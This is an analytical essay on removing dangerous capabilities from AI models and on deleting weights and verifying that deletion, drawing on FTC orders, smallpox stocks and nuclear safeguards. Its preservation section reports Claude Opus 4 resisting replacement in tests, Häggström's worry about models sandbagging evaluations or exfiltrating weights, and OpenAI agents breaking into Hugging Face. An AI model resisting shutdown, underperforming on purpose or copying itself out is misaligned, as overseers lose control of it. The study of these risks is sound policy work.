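Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article lost only its unwanted passages. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

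An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with one 7,000th of the training computation, but needed about one 30th to match the document-filtered model. These figures measure how little medicine the filtered models knew at the start. The differences were smaller when the models were taught medicine afterwards. To bring a 1.8-billion-weight model up to the unfiltered standard, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU.

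That last figure fits poorly with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two teams removed different subjects, compared filtering with different methods and used models of different sizes, so either result could apply only to its own set-up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also gives the tenfold figure, but it comes from the same experiment, which the institute's staff helped to run.

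Rathi and Radford's results on size are more worrying, because the larger the model, the smaller the share of its original training an attacker needed to restore the ability. This held for both filtering and RMU, although RMU weakened faster as models grew. Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many weights as their largest model. If the trend continues to that size, percentages from small research models overstate the share of training needed to restore the ability in the models that governments worry about.

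How well filtering works also depends on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computers. Mistral would struggle to decide which texts to leave out, because a programmer who repairs security holes has to be able to find them.

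### Models to keep and models to retire

Unlearning is worth doing for a model that stays in use on the developer's own servers. It is quick and cheap, and customers can't retrain the model without access to the weights, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. But Łucki and colleagues found that placing certain text before a question raised the RMU model's score on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 53.9%, without any change to the weights. A thief who stole the weights could recover even more of the capability, so the developer should guard the unlearned weights as closely as the originals.

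If the developer intends to publish the weights, only distillation and filtering offer much protection. For a final training run of €60 million, distillation would cost Mistral another €36 million to €48 million, assuming that the share Lee and colleagues measured on toy models applies to large ones. Retraining on filtered data would cost the full €60 million plus the cost of filtering. Distillation makes most sense for a developer that wants a smaller version of its model anyway, and filtering for one about to train its next model. For hacking skills, the evidence that either would hold is still too weak to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without them.

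A model that nobody will use again has no useful abilities to protect, so there is little reason to use a selective method. Light noise, pruning or rounding would also be a poor choice, because the resulting file would look harmless but someone might repair it. If researchers may want to study the model later, the developer should lock it away intact, because damage could spoil what they want to examine. Otherwise, the developer could apply noise at full strength (α = 1), but that replaces every weight with a random number, which amounts to erasing the file.

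## Deletion: what it removes, what it leaves, and the case for keeping a copy

Erasing one drive full of weights takes a few hours at most, or under a second if the developer encrypted the weights beforehand, but finding all the other copies takes longer. Deletion also leaves researchers nothing to examine, so people disagree about whether a developer should delete even a very dangerous model.

### Erasing a drive

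Ordinary deletion usually just removes a file's entry from an index and marks its space as free. The contents can stay on the drive until other data overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three more thorough methods. "Clearing" usually means overwriting everything on the drive that a user can reach, which prevents someone with ordinary software from recovering the data. "Purging" generally relies on special commands built into the drive and should prevent recovery even by an advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive usable. "Destroying" means ruining the drive, for instance by melting or burning it.

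Overwriting is unreliable on flash memory, which many data centres use. A flash drive spreads data across its cells so that none wears out early, and it keeps spare cells that the user can't address. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage but the user can address only 900 GB, so overwriting could miss up to 124 GB, equal to about 8% of Kimi K3's file. A fragment that size would not run as a model, but several drives might hold different parts of the same file. Crude physical damage is also unreliable. A laboratory may be able to read what is left of a drive that has been shot through, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data.

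Destroying the encryption key is faster than overwriting or melting the drives. If a drive holds only encrypted weights, erasing the 32-byte key makes them unreadable, however large the file is. This may be the only workable method in a commercial cloud, where customers can't get at the physical drives. It also disables encrypted copies the developer has lost track of, including stolen ones, as long as they depend on the same key, while overwriting and melting affect only the drives that someone has found.

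The method fails if anyone saved the weights unencrypted on the drive first, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup or in escrow. A developer that may want to erase a model this way therefore has to encrypt the first checkpoint before saving it. In the final version of its guidance, released in September, NIST (2025) also clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys it manages outside the drive.

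### Finding the copies and what outlasts them

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of that data. Knowing where the weights are is the hardest part of deleting a model in daily use.

Suppose Mistral had run the preview of Large 4 on 50 machines, each with the weights on its own disk. Suppose it had also saved 40 checkpoints, backed each one up at a second site, and let a cloud company run the model on another 20 machines. With these invented figures, there would be 50 + 80 + 20 = 150 files to erase. Compressed versions, copies for outside testers and engineers' experiments would add more. Copies in the chips' working memory are less of a problem, because they disappear when the power goes off.

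Even if Mistral erased every copy of the weights, it could use its data, code and staff to rebuild the model for less than the original cost. Some of the model's abilities might also survive in other models, such as smaller ones distilled from it or a successor trained partly on its outputs. Anyone who orders a deletion has to decide whether to include those models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

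The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019 because of illegally collected data rather than dangerous abilities. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that a company should not profit from such data or from any algorithm built with it, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

| Case | What the company had to delete | Deadline |
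|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms or equations derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models developed with face data and other biometric data from users of its photo app | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models developed with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children | 90 days |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers' photos and videos, and algorithms developed with them | 45 days for the photos and videos |

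Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data through a Facebook app. The FTC's *Final Order* also required it to name everyone it had shared the data with. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute, so it is doubtful that anyone was left to carry out the order.

The Everalbum case is better documented. The company ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report a year later. The FTC could also demand documents within ten days, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. The order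 did not prescribe a method of erasure or require an outsider to examine the company's disks.

World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021) records that the group asked for the compliance report's release, which is why the public can read it. By then, Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. Paravision wrote only one sentence about the deletion, saying that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. It reported elsewhere that its technology was among the highest ranked in the world and that it had trained the software it was selling on other images, which came from public collections, consenting employees and paid suppliers.

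Paravision had released that replacement in September 2020, months before the FTC announced the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. So the company had already rebuilt the capability before it had to give up the old models. That was a reasonable outcome for a privacy case, because the company's offence was using photos it shouldn't have used. If the FTC had been worried about face recognition itself, the order would have achieved almost nothing. An order against a dangerous capability would also have to forbid the developer to rebuild it.

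The later cases followed the same pattern. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo also had to swear to the deletion. A court approved their settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC (2022). The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, went further. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to tell other companies to delete the images and any algorithms they had developed from them. HIPAA Journal reports that it had 60 days to identify the recipients of the photos and instruct them. A company that sends such instructions has little means of checking whether the recipients follow them.

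A deletion can also come too late to matter much. In April 2026 the face recognition company Clarifai certified that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. It had received the photos in 2014, and in twelve years a company can build several generations of products on what it learned from the first. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that Clarifai never said how long it had used the models, and that the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

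### Copyright suits

Copyright owners have asked for deletion too. US law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies when it decides a case, and in 2023 the New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. The defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, deny infringing its copyright. On 4 September 2026 all three companies presented their arguments for summary judgment, which would settle at least part of the dispute without a trial (Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026)).

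Until such a case ends, the defendant normally has to preserve the evidence, which may include the models that the plaintiff wants destroyed. That July, the Times and other publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to The Next Web's *News outlets ask a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The FTC's order to Everalbum allowed for conflicts between deleting and preserving material by letting the company keep anything that a court or agency required, as long as it reported what it had kept and deleted it afterwards. A government that wanted a dangerous model erased would first need to decide whether to keep a copy as evidence.

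Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI has released several generations of models since the Times sued. It would now lose little capability if it had to delete only the models that existed in 2023, but deleting every later model trained on Times articles could shut down much of its business. In a 2025 settlement with authors over pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any model.

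### Anthropic's reasons for keeping models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025)). Storing the weights costs little, but keeping a model available to customers is expensive, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Even so, Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users, although it formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026)).

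Anthropic gave several reasons for avoiding the permanent loss of a model. Some users value a particular model even after a better one comes out. Researchers can learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though Anthropic called this its most speculative reason.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the test left it no acceptable way to prevent this, sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to behave this way if they are not deleted when retired. This reasoning holds only if the behaviour in tests carries over to real use, and if information about the promise reaches the model and changes what it does. Anthropic's announcement gave evidence only of the behaviour in tests.

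In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's promise an excellent first step and wanted the company to find practical ways to keep old models accessible.

### Häggström's objection

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the user and research arguments for preservation fairly obvious, and he thinks possible model welfare deserves some precaution. He rejects the safety argument, arguing that a company that has to adjust its policies to avoid provoking an AI should never have deployed it. That is a good reason not to build such a model, but it doesn't settle what to do with one that already exists.

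His main objection concerns a model that turns out, after release, to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can design biological weapons. He considers this plausible because tests before release are unreliable. People kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. His point about testing is hard to dispute, since no developer can try every question that millions of users will ask.

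Häggström next points out that an outsider could steal a stored copy, or that the model itself or a related one could smuggle it out. The second possibility seems less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although they did not copy their own weights. An encrypted file on a disconnected drive would be much harder to reach than a model in daily use, and a model that nobody is running can't do anything. The risk is still not zero, and it accumulates. If the chance of theft is p in each year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

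1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With p = 1%, this is about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty.

He concludes that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless. Whether that follows depends on what the copy is good for and how much harm a thief could add with it. On a simple calculation, keeping a model for t years is worthwhile only if

B > (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ) × H

where B is the benefit of keeping it and H is the extra harm from a theft, compared with what the thief could already do with other models. If an equally dangerous model is free to download, H is close to zero and deletion protects nobody. If the model is far ahead of all others and could help someone kill millions of people, H is so large that even a theft risk of one in a thousand may be too much. H also tends to fall as other developers catch up, so the copy is most dangerous in the months just after the discovery.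 Unfortunately, that is also when researchers most need it, because they want to know whether the next models will have the same ability.

Häggström therefore thinks that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case and should not have made it. The promise has no exception for dangerous models, but it doesn't cover a model that Anthropic has neither released nor used much internally, so the company could still erase one that failed early tests. For models already in use, Häggström is right that the promise needs an exception. Adding one might weaken whatever reassurance the promise provides, which might make a model more likely to hide a dangerous ability. But a developer that promises to keep every model, however dangerous, gives up the option of deleting one, which it may urgently need.

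### An offline copy with an expiry date

A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested a compromise in which the developer would move the dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection. Safety researchers could study it there for a time, and the developer might set a date for permanently deleting it.

This would preserve most of what Anthropic wants to protect. Researchers could examine the model, and its weights would still exist if evidence about its welfare emerged before the expiry date. Only ordinary users would lose access immediately, and they would have to lose it anyway if the model were that dangerous. An expiry date also limits t in the calculation above, and most of the useful research would probably happen early.

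A file with a built-in expiry date can still be opened after that date if someone changes the clock or copies the file first. The holders of a split key can enforce the date by destroying their shares when it arrives. If opening the file takes k of n shares, it becomes permanently unreadable once n − k + 1 holders have destroyed theirs. With a rule of three shares out of five, any three holders can end access, even if the other two object. This works only if the researchers never made an unencrypted copy, so they should work on machines that stay at the site and are destroyed by the operators afterwards.

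The rule should also require the holders to agree before the model can be kept past its deletion date, so that if they deadlock, each holder carries out the existing instruction to delete. If they had to agree to delete it instead, a deadlock would preserve the weights.

### Smallpox

Governments have argued over a similar choice since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Like model weights and unlike plutonium, the virus can be copied. A laboratory can grow any amount of it from a single vial, so a thief would need only a small sample, and the owner might not notice the loss.

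Keeping the virus had already proved dangerous. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Over the next few years, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official stocks remained. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The other was moved from Moscow in 1994 to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

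A WHO committee recommended destroying both stocks in 1986. The deadline moved from the end of 1993 to June 1995, then to June 1999 and the end of 2002. In 2002 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, allowed the two countries to keep the virus for further research and set no new date. Supporters of keeping it could point out that researchers used the live virus to test new drugs and vaccines, and that in 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox. Opponents replied that the essential work was finished and that each new project served as a reason to delay destruction.

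Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the expiry date failed mainly because the United States and Russia each held a complete stock of the virus. Neither needed anyone's help to keep its stock, and neither wanted to destroy its own while the other's remained. Splitting the key to a model avoids this problem because no single holder has a usable copy. Governments could still press all the holders to extend the date, and research on a dangerous model would probably raise new questions, as research on the virus did.

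Destroying the official stocks might also have missed some of the virus. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and at least two still contained live virus.

Scientists published the smallpox virus's complete genome in the early 1990s, partly so that the information would outlast the samples. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a close relative with a slightly longer genome, from mail-ordered DNA fragments. The work required expert skills, about $100,000 and roughly half a year. Destroying the samples would therefore no longer put smallpox permanently out of reach. But the case for keeping them is also weaker, because researchers with a good enough reason could have the virus rebuilt.

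A developer could use the same approach by erasing a dangerous model's weights and locking away the data and code. Recovering the model would mean retraining it on thousands of chips for weeks, which is much harder to hide than copying a drive, though it gets cheaper every year. The retrained model would have different weights, so it might not have the fault researchers wanted to examine, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the original model's survival matters. The developer should therefore probably study the original offline for a fixed period, then erase it and keep only what is needed to rebuild it. If it can't provide a secure site for that period, it should erase the weights straight away.

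## Counting copies: can anyone show that none remain?

A developer that has erased every copy it knows about may still have to convince others that none remain. Nuclear inspectors have a similar task when a state declares its uranium and plutonium, and they begin with bookkeeping.

### Balancing the books for plutonium

Material accountancy means checking by measurement that the material present equals what the records say should be there. The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and keeps accounts for each one. About once a year the staff take stock. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the operator has to list all the nuclear material in an area, with its type, quantity, location and form, such as powder or pellets. IAEA inspectors check the list against their own measurements and work out how much is missing:

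material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity.

This works well for sealed cans, which inspectors can count, but less well in a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks in solution. A large plant separates about 8 tonnes a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

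A thief could take even more than that without much risk. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and the inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty. They would have to set the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. They would have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it exceeded that level by another 132 kg, for a total of about 263 kg.

Taking stock every month helps only partly. A month's output is 667 kg, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel and total about 23 kg over the year. But if they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kg again.

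Large discrepancies also occur without theft. In the 1990s, the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 70 kg of plutonium. It had collected as dust inside the equipment, and the operator had to take much of the equipment apart to recover it. Because accounting is so imprecise in plants like these, inspectors also depend on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

### South Africa's past production

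A balance checks only the material that a state has declared. If the state has a second, undeclared plant, the books of the first can still balance perfectly. The hardest thing for an inspector to confirm is that a declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Baker explains that the IAEA looks for undeclared sites by analysing its own limited information and relying on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

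South Africa gave the IAEA an unusually good chance to check whether a country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, but President de Klerk did not publicly admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993.

They worked backwards from the operating records of the enrichment plant, which had closed in 1990. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

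feed × f = product × p + tails × t

Making 1 kg of 90% highly enriched uranium (HEU) requires a feed of 194.7 kg of natural uranium, which contains 1.384 kg of uranium-235. Of that, 0.9 kg goes into the product and 0.484 kg stays in the tails, the depleted uranium left over. An inspector who knows the feed and measures the tails can therefore calculate how much HEU the plant made, even if some of it is hidden.

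If the measured share of uranium-235 in the tails is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the estimate of enriched uranium produced changes by about 2%. With a stock of several hundred kilograms, an error of a few hundredths of a point can hide enough material for a bomb. The first calculations showed a discrepancy, but after going through the records in detail, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

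That conclusion falls short of proof, but other governments accepted it. It also depended on cooperation from South Africa, which had kept the plant's records, opened sites that the inspectors asked to see and let them question former staff.

### Iran's missing uranium

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from information such as the plants' past operating records.

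Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

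A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, how enriched it was or where it was. Satellite images had shown the agency vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", which Al-Monitor (2026) explains as losing track of material after going too long without oversight.

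Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's report of 13 November, in which the IAEA says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside.

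On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, for instance diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the November report. Iran argues that American threats of further attacks make normal inspections impossible.

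In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed sites, but that nothing could replace access (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, 2026). Four Western governments pressed Iran again on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). By then, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

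None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. If Iran lets the inspectors back in, they can weigh the uranium that is there and compare the result with 440.9 kg. They may have to dig some of it out of collapsed tunnels, and they may never account for every kilogram. But if they find 440 kg, they will know that nearly all of it is still there, however long they were away.

### Why the balance fails for copies

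No such recovery is possible with model weights. In the earlier example, Mistral had 150 files to erase. Suppose one thief secretly removes 8 kg from the plutonium store described above and another secretly copies one of Mistral's files.

| | Plutonium store | Mistral's files |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 150 |
| Recorded receipts | 100 kg | 0 |
| Recorded shipments | 80 kg | 0 |
| Expected closing stock | 520 kg | 150 |
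| Closing stock after the secret act | 512 kg | 150 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |

Stealing plutonium leaves the store short by the amount taken. Copying model weights removes nothing from the original, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing, whether there were no secret copies or a thousand.

The method used in South Africa does not work for model weights either. An enrichment plant uses up uranium feed and leaves depleted tails, so inspectors can work out years later how much enriched uranium it made. Copying a file uses up no material and leaves at most a log entry, which someone can edit or prevent by turning logging off. Old electricity bills and chip records might show roughly how much computation went into training a model, but not how many times anyone copied it.

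A short gap in oversight therefore leaves permanent doubt about how many copies exist. A file the size of Kimi K3 takes about 21 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If inspectors lost sight of it for half an hour, they could find the original intact and still not know whether a second copy existed.

Inspectors could search for a hidden copy. If a data centre has 10,000 drives and one of them holds a copy, checking 1,000 at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. But an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data, so the inspectors might not recognise it. The drive may also be in somebody's home, where they would have no reason to look. Plutonium, by contrast, gives off radiation that detectors at a gate can pick up.

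Krawec proposed a list of a data centre's hardware, including its chips, memory, storage units and cooling systems, as an AI counterpart to the nuclear inventory. Listing hardware is sensible because a chip cannot be copied the way a file can. However, the list would include only the number of drives, not the data stored on them. Krawec considers even this list hard to obtain at present because no international body has the power to demand it from companies.

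### Proving that one device is empty

Inspectors can better verify erasure on the drives they know about. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices, such as sensors, that might be infected with malware. The owner wants to be sure that a device's old contents are gone, even if its software gives false reports.

The inspector generates as much random data as the device can hold and sends it over. The device stores the data and then sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it correctly must have used its entire memory and has no room left for anything old. If it had secretly kept b bits of its old contents, it would have been b bits short of space for the new data and would have had to guess them. The chance of guessing correctly is

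2⁻ᵇ

For ten bits, this is about one in a thousand. For a 256-bit encryption key, it is effectively zero, so the test would expose a drive that had kept only the key to the weights.

Instead of sending all the data back, the device can return a hash of the data together with a fresh random number, as in the remote check on a frozen file. The inspector has to send that number after all the data, since otherwise the device could compute the hash piece by piece and discard the data as it arrived. The inspector can't save time by sending a short formula for generating the random data, since the device could store the formula without overwriting the rest of its memory. Filling a 2 TB drive at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes.

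To use this test on weights, the inspector must know how much data the device can really hold. Otherwise a flash drive could pass with old data still in its spare cells. The device must also be cut off from other machines, or it could store the random data elsewhere and fetch it back when asked.

If both conditions hold, Mistral could prove that all 150 of its declared drives are empty. That would be useful because a physical test would replace the kind of sworn statement the FTC accepts. But the proof covers only the drives that Mistral presents, so the company could leave out a 151st drive if it had one.

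### Certified deletion with quantum states

Holders of one kind of data can prove that no copy remains. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described this kind of proof in 2020 as "certified deletion". It depends on the rule in quantum physics that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

The reason takes only a few lines. A photon, a particle of light, can be in a state written |0⟩, in a state |1⟩ or in a combination of both. Suppose a machine could copy the two basic states, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum physics is linear, so the machine must treat a combination as the sum of its parts. Given the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it would produce

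(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

Two true copies of that state would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

These are different states, so a machine that copies the basic states correctly must fail on the combination.

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encrypts a message with random bits and encodes those bits in a row of photons, each polarised either vertically or horizontally. The sender scatters check photons among them, each polarised along one of the two diagonals. The recipient doesn't know which photons are which and can't read the message without the sender's key. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon along the diagonals and reports the results. The results for the check photons must match what the sender prepared. Measuring the other photons this way gives random results and destroys the bits they carried, so the recipient can no longer read the message even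 with the key.

A cheat who wanted to keep the message would have to measure vertically and horizontally instead. Each check result would then be right only half the time, so with 100 check photons, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in 10³⁰. Someone who cheated on just a few photons might escape notice. The sender therefore mixes the random bits together so that knowing a few of them reveals practically nothing.

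No procedure can give ordinary files this protection, because a holder can copy the file first and then follow the deletion procedure on one copy. The certificate would still be valid, since the other copy wasn't used to produce it. Model weights are ordinary data from the first step of training, and they must be in that form for chips to run them. Encoding them in photons afterwards wouldn't affect the copies the developer already had.

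The scheme could at most help with locking weights away. An institute that held its share of the key as a quantum state could later prove that it had destroyed the share without keeping a copy. But the share might have to last for years, and laboratories have so far preserved such states for hours at best.

### Barnett's argument and logs begun before training

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". He argues that ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips before anyone thinks of deleting them. He also argues that a model dangerous enough for states to want it erased would be extremely useful to whoever kept it, so rivals would have good reason to suspect a hidden copy, and an honest state could not prove that it had none. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for an international halt to advanced AI development,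 and his conclusion supports that position. But nothing in the work on erasure proofs or certified deletion contradicts him.

The most promising answer is to record every copy from the beginning. Before training starts, the developer and the inspectors would agree that the model may exist only in one building. The chips would encrypt each checkpoint before saving it, and each time a machine saved or moved a copy, it would add an entry to a log that the inspectors also hold. Any drive leaving the building would go through a security check at the door and then to a shredder or furnace. To delete the model, the inspectors would follow the log from device to device, run an erasure test on each one and watch the developer destroy the encryption keys.

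Starting the log before the weights exist is much better than starting it afterwards. Inspectors would have to rule out only a failure of the log in one building, rather than a copy anywhere in the world. In nuclear terms, they would have continuity of knowledge from before the material existed.

A limit on outgoing data would strengthen the case. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 GB a day can leave through the network. If training takes 100 days and only the checkpoints from the last ten are dangerous, at most 108 GB of them can have leaked by the end of training, about 7% of a file the size of Kimi K3. After a further year of use, the total could reach about 4 TB, more than two complete copies. A developer's claim to have deleted a model therefore becomes less credible the longer the model stays in use.

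Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs would be enough, because someone might extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which the logs would not record. Such an attack works out what a chip is calculating from its power consumption or the radio waves it gives off. He adds that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer owns the hardware.

This gap is real, but probably not the one most likely to be exploited. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks mainly on small networks running on simple chips, and reading out trillions of weights would be much harder. A dishonest developer would find it easier to wire a few extra machines into the cluster before the inspectors arrived, or to pay someone to carry a drive out of the building. Inspectors would do well to spend most of their effort on the building, the wiring and the staff.

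Staff may be the best source of evidence about copies not recorded in the log. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking a wide range of claims about AI, and both methods have strong precedents. A secret copy of a large model is of little use unless several people know about it, because people have to run the machines. A copy that one person keeps on a drive for later is much harder to find through interviews or whistleblowers.

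Barnett therefore wants governments, as a minimum response to the creation of such a model, to monitor the developer's inference and watch for weights leaving the company, though he warns that the weights may have left before the monitoring began. Timing is also a problem for the log, because nobody knows before training whether a model will be dangerous. A government that wants to be able to verify a deletion has to require logging for every large training run, including the many that will not produce a dangerous model.

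## Controlling the chips that run the weights

Inspectors can't count the copies of a weights file, but they can count the chips needed to run any copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study of possible treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Most detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore start with chips.

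### Chips compared with fissile material

AI chips resemble fissile material most closely in how hard they are to make. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading ones, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and write that other states could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory had shut down. A chip factory would be much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which can fit inside a tunnel.

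Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so counting them involves none of the measurement error that can leave 80 kg of plutonium in doubt at a reprocessing plant. If inspectors lose access for a year, they can recount the chips when they return, just as they could weigh Iran's uranium.

A chip gives off no radiation for a detector to pick up, but it does need electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, this supported about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Each therefore needed about 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would need 110 megawatts, as much as 87,000 American homes, while a server with eight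 chips would need as much as seven.

Trade in AI chips is much harder to track than trade in plutonium, which travels rarely and under guard. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Some chips also cross borders illegally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted NVIDIA chips went to China in 2024.

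The biggest difference from fissile material is that the same chip can choose advertisements, model proteins or run a dangerous AI model, whereas an inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A rule covering every AI chip would therefore affect many businesses that have never trained a language model.

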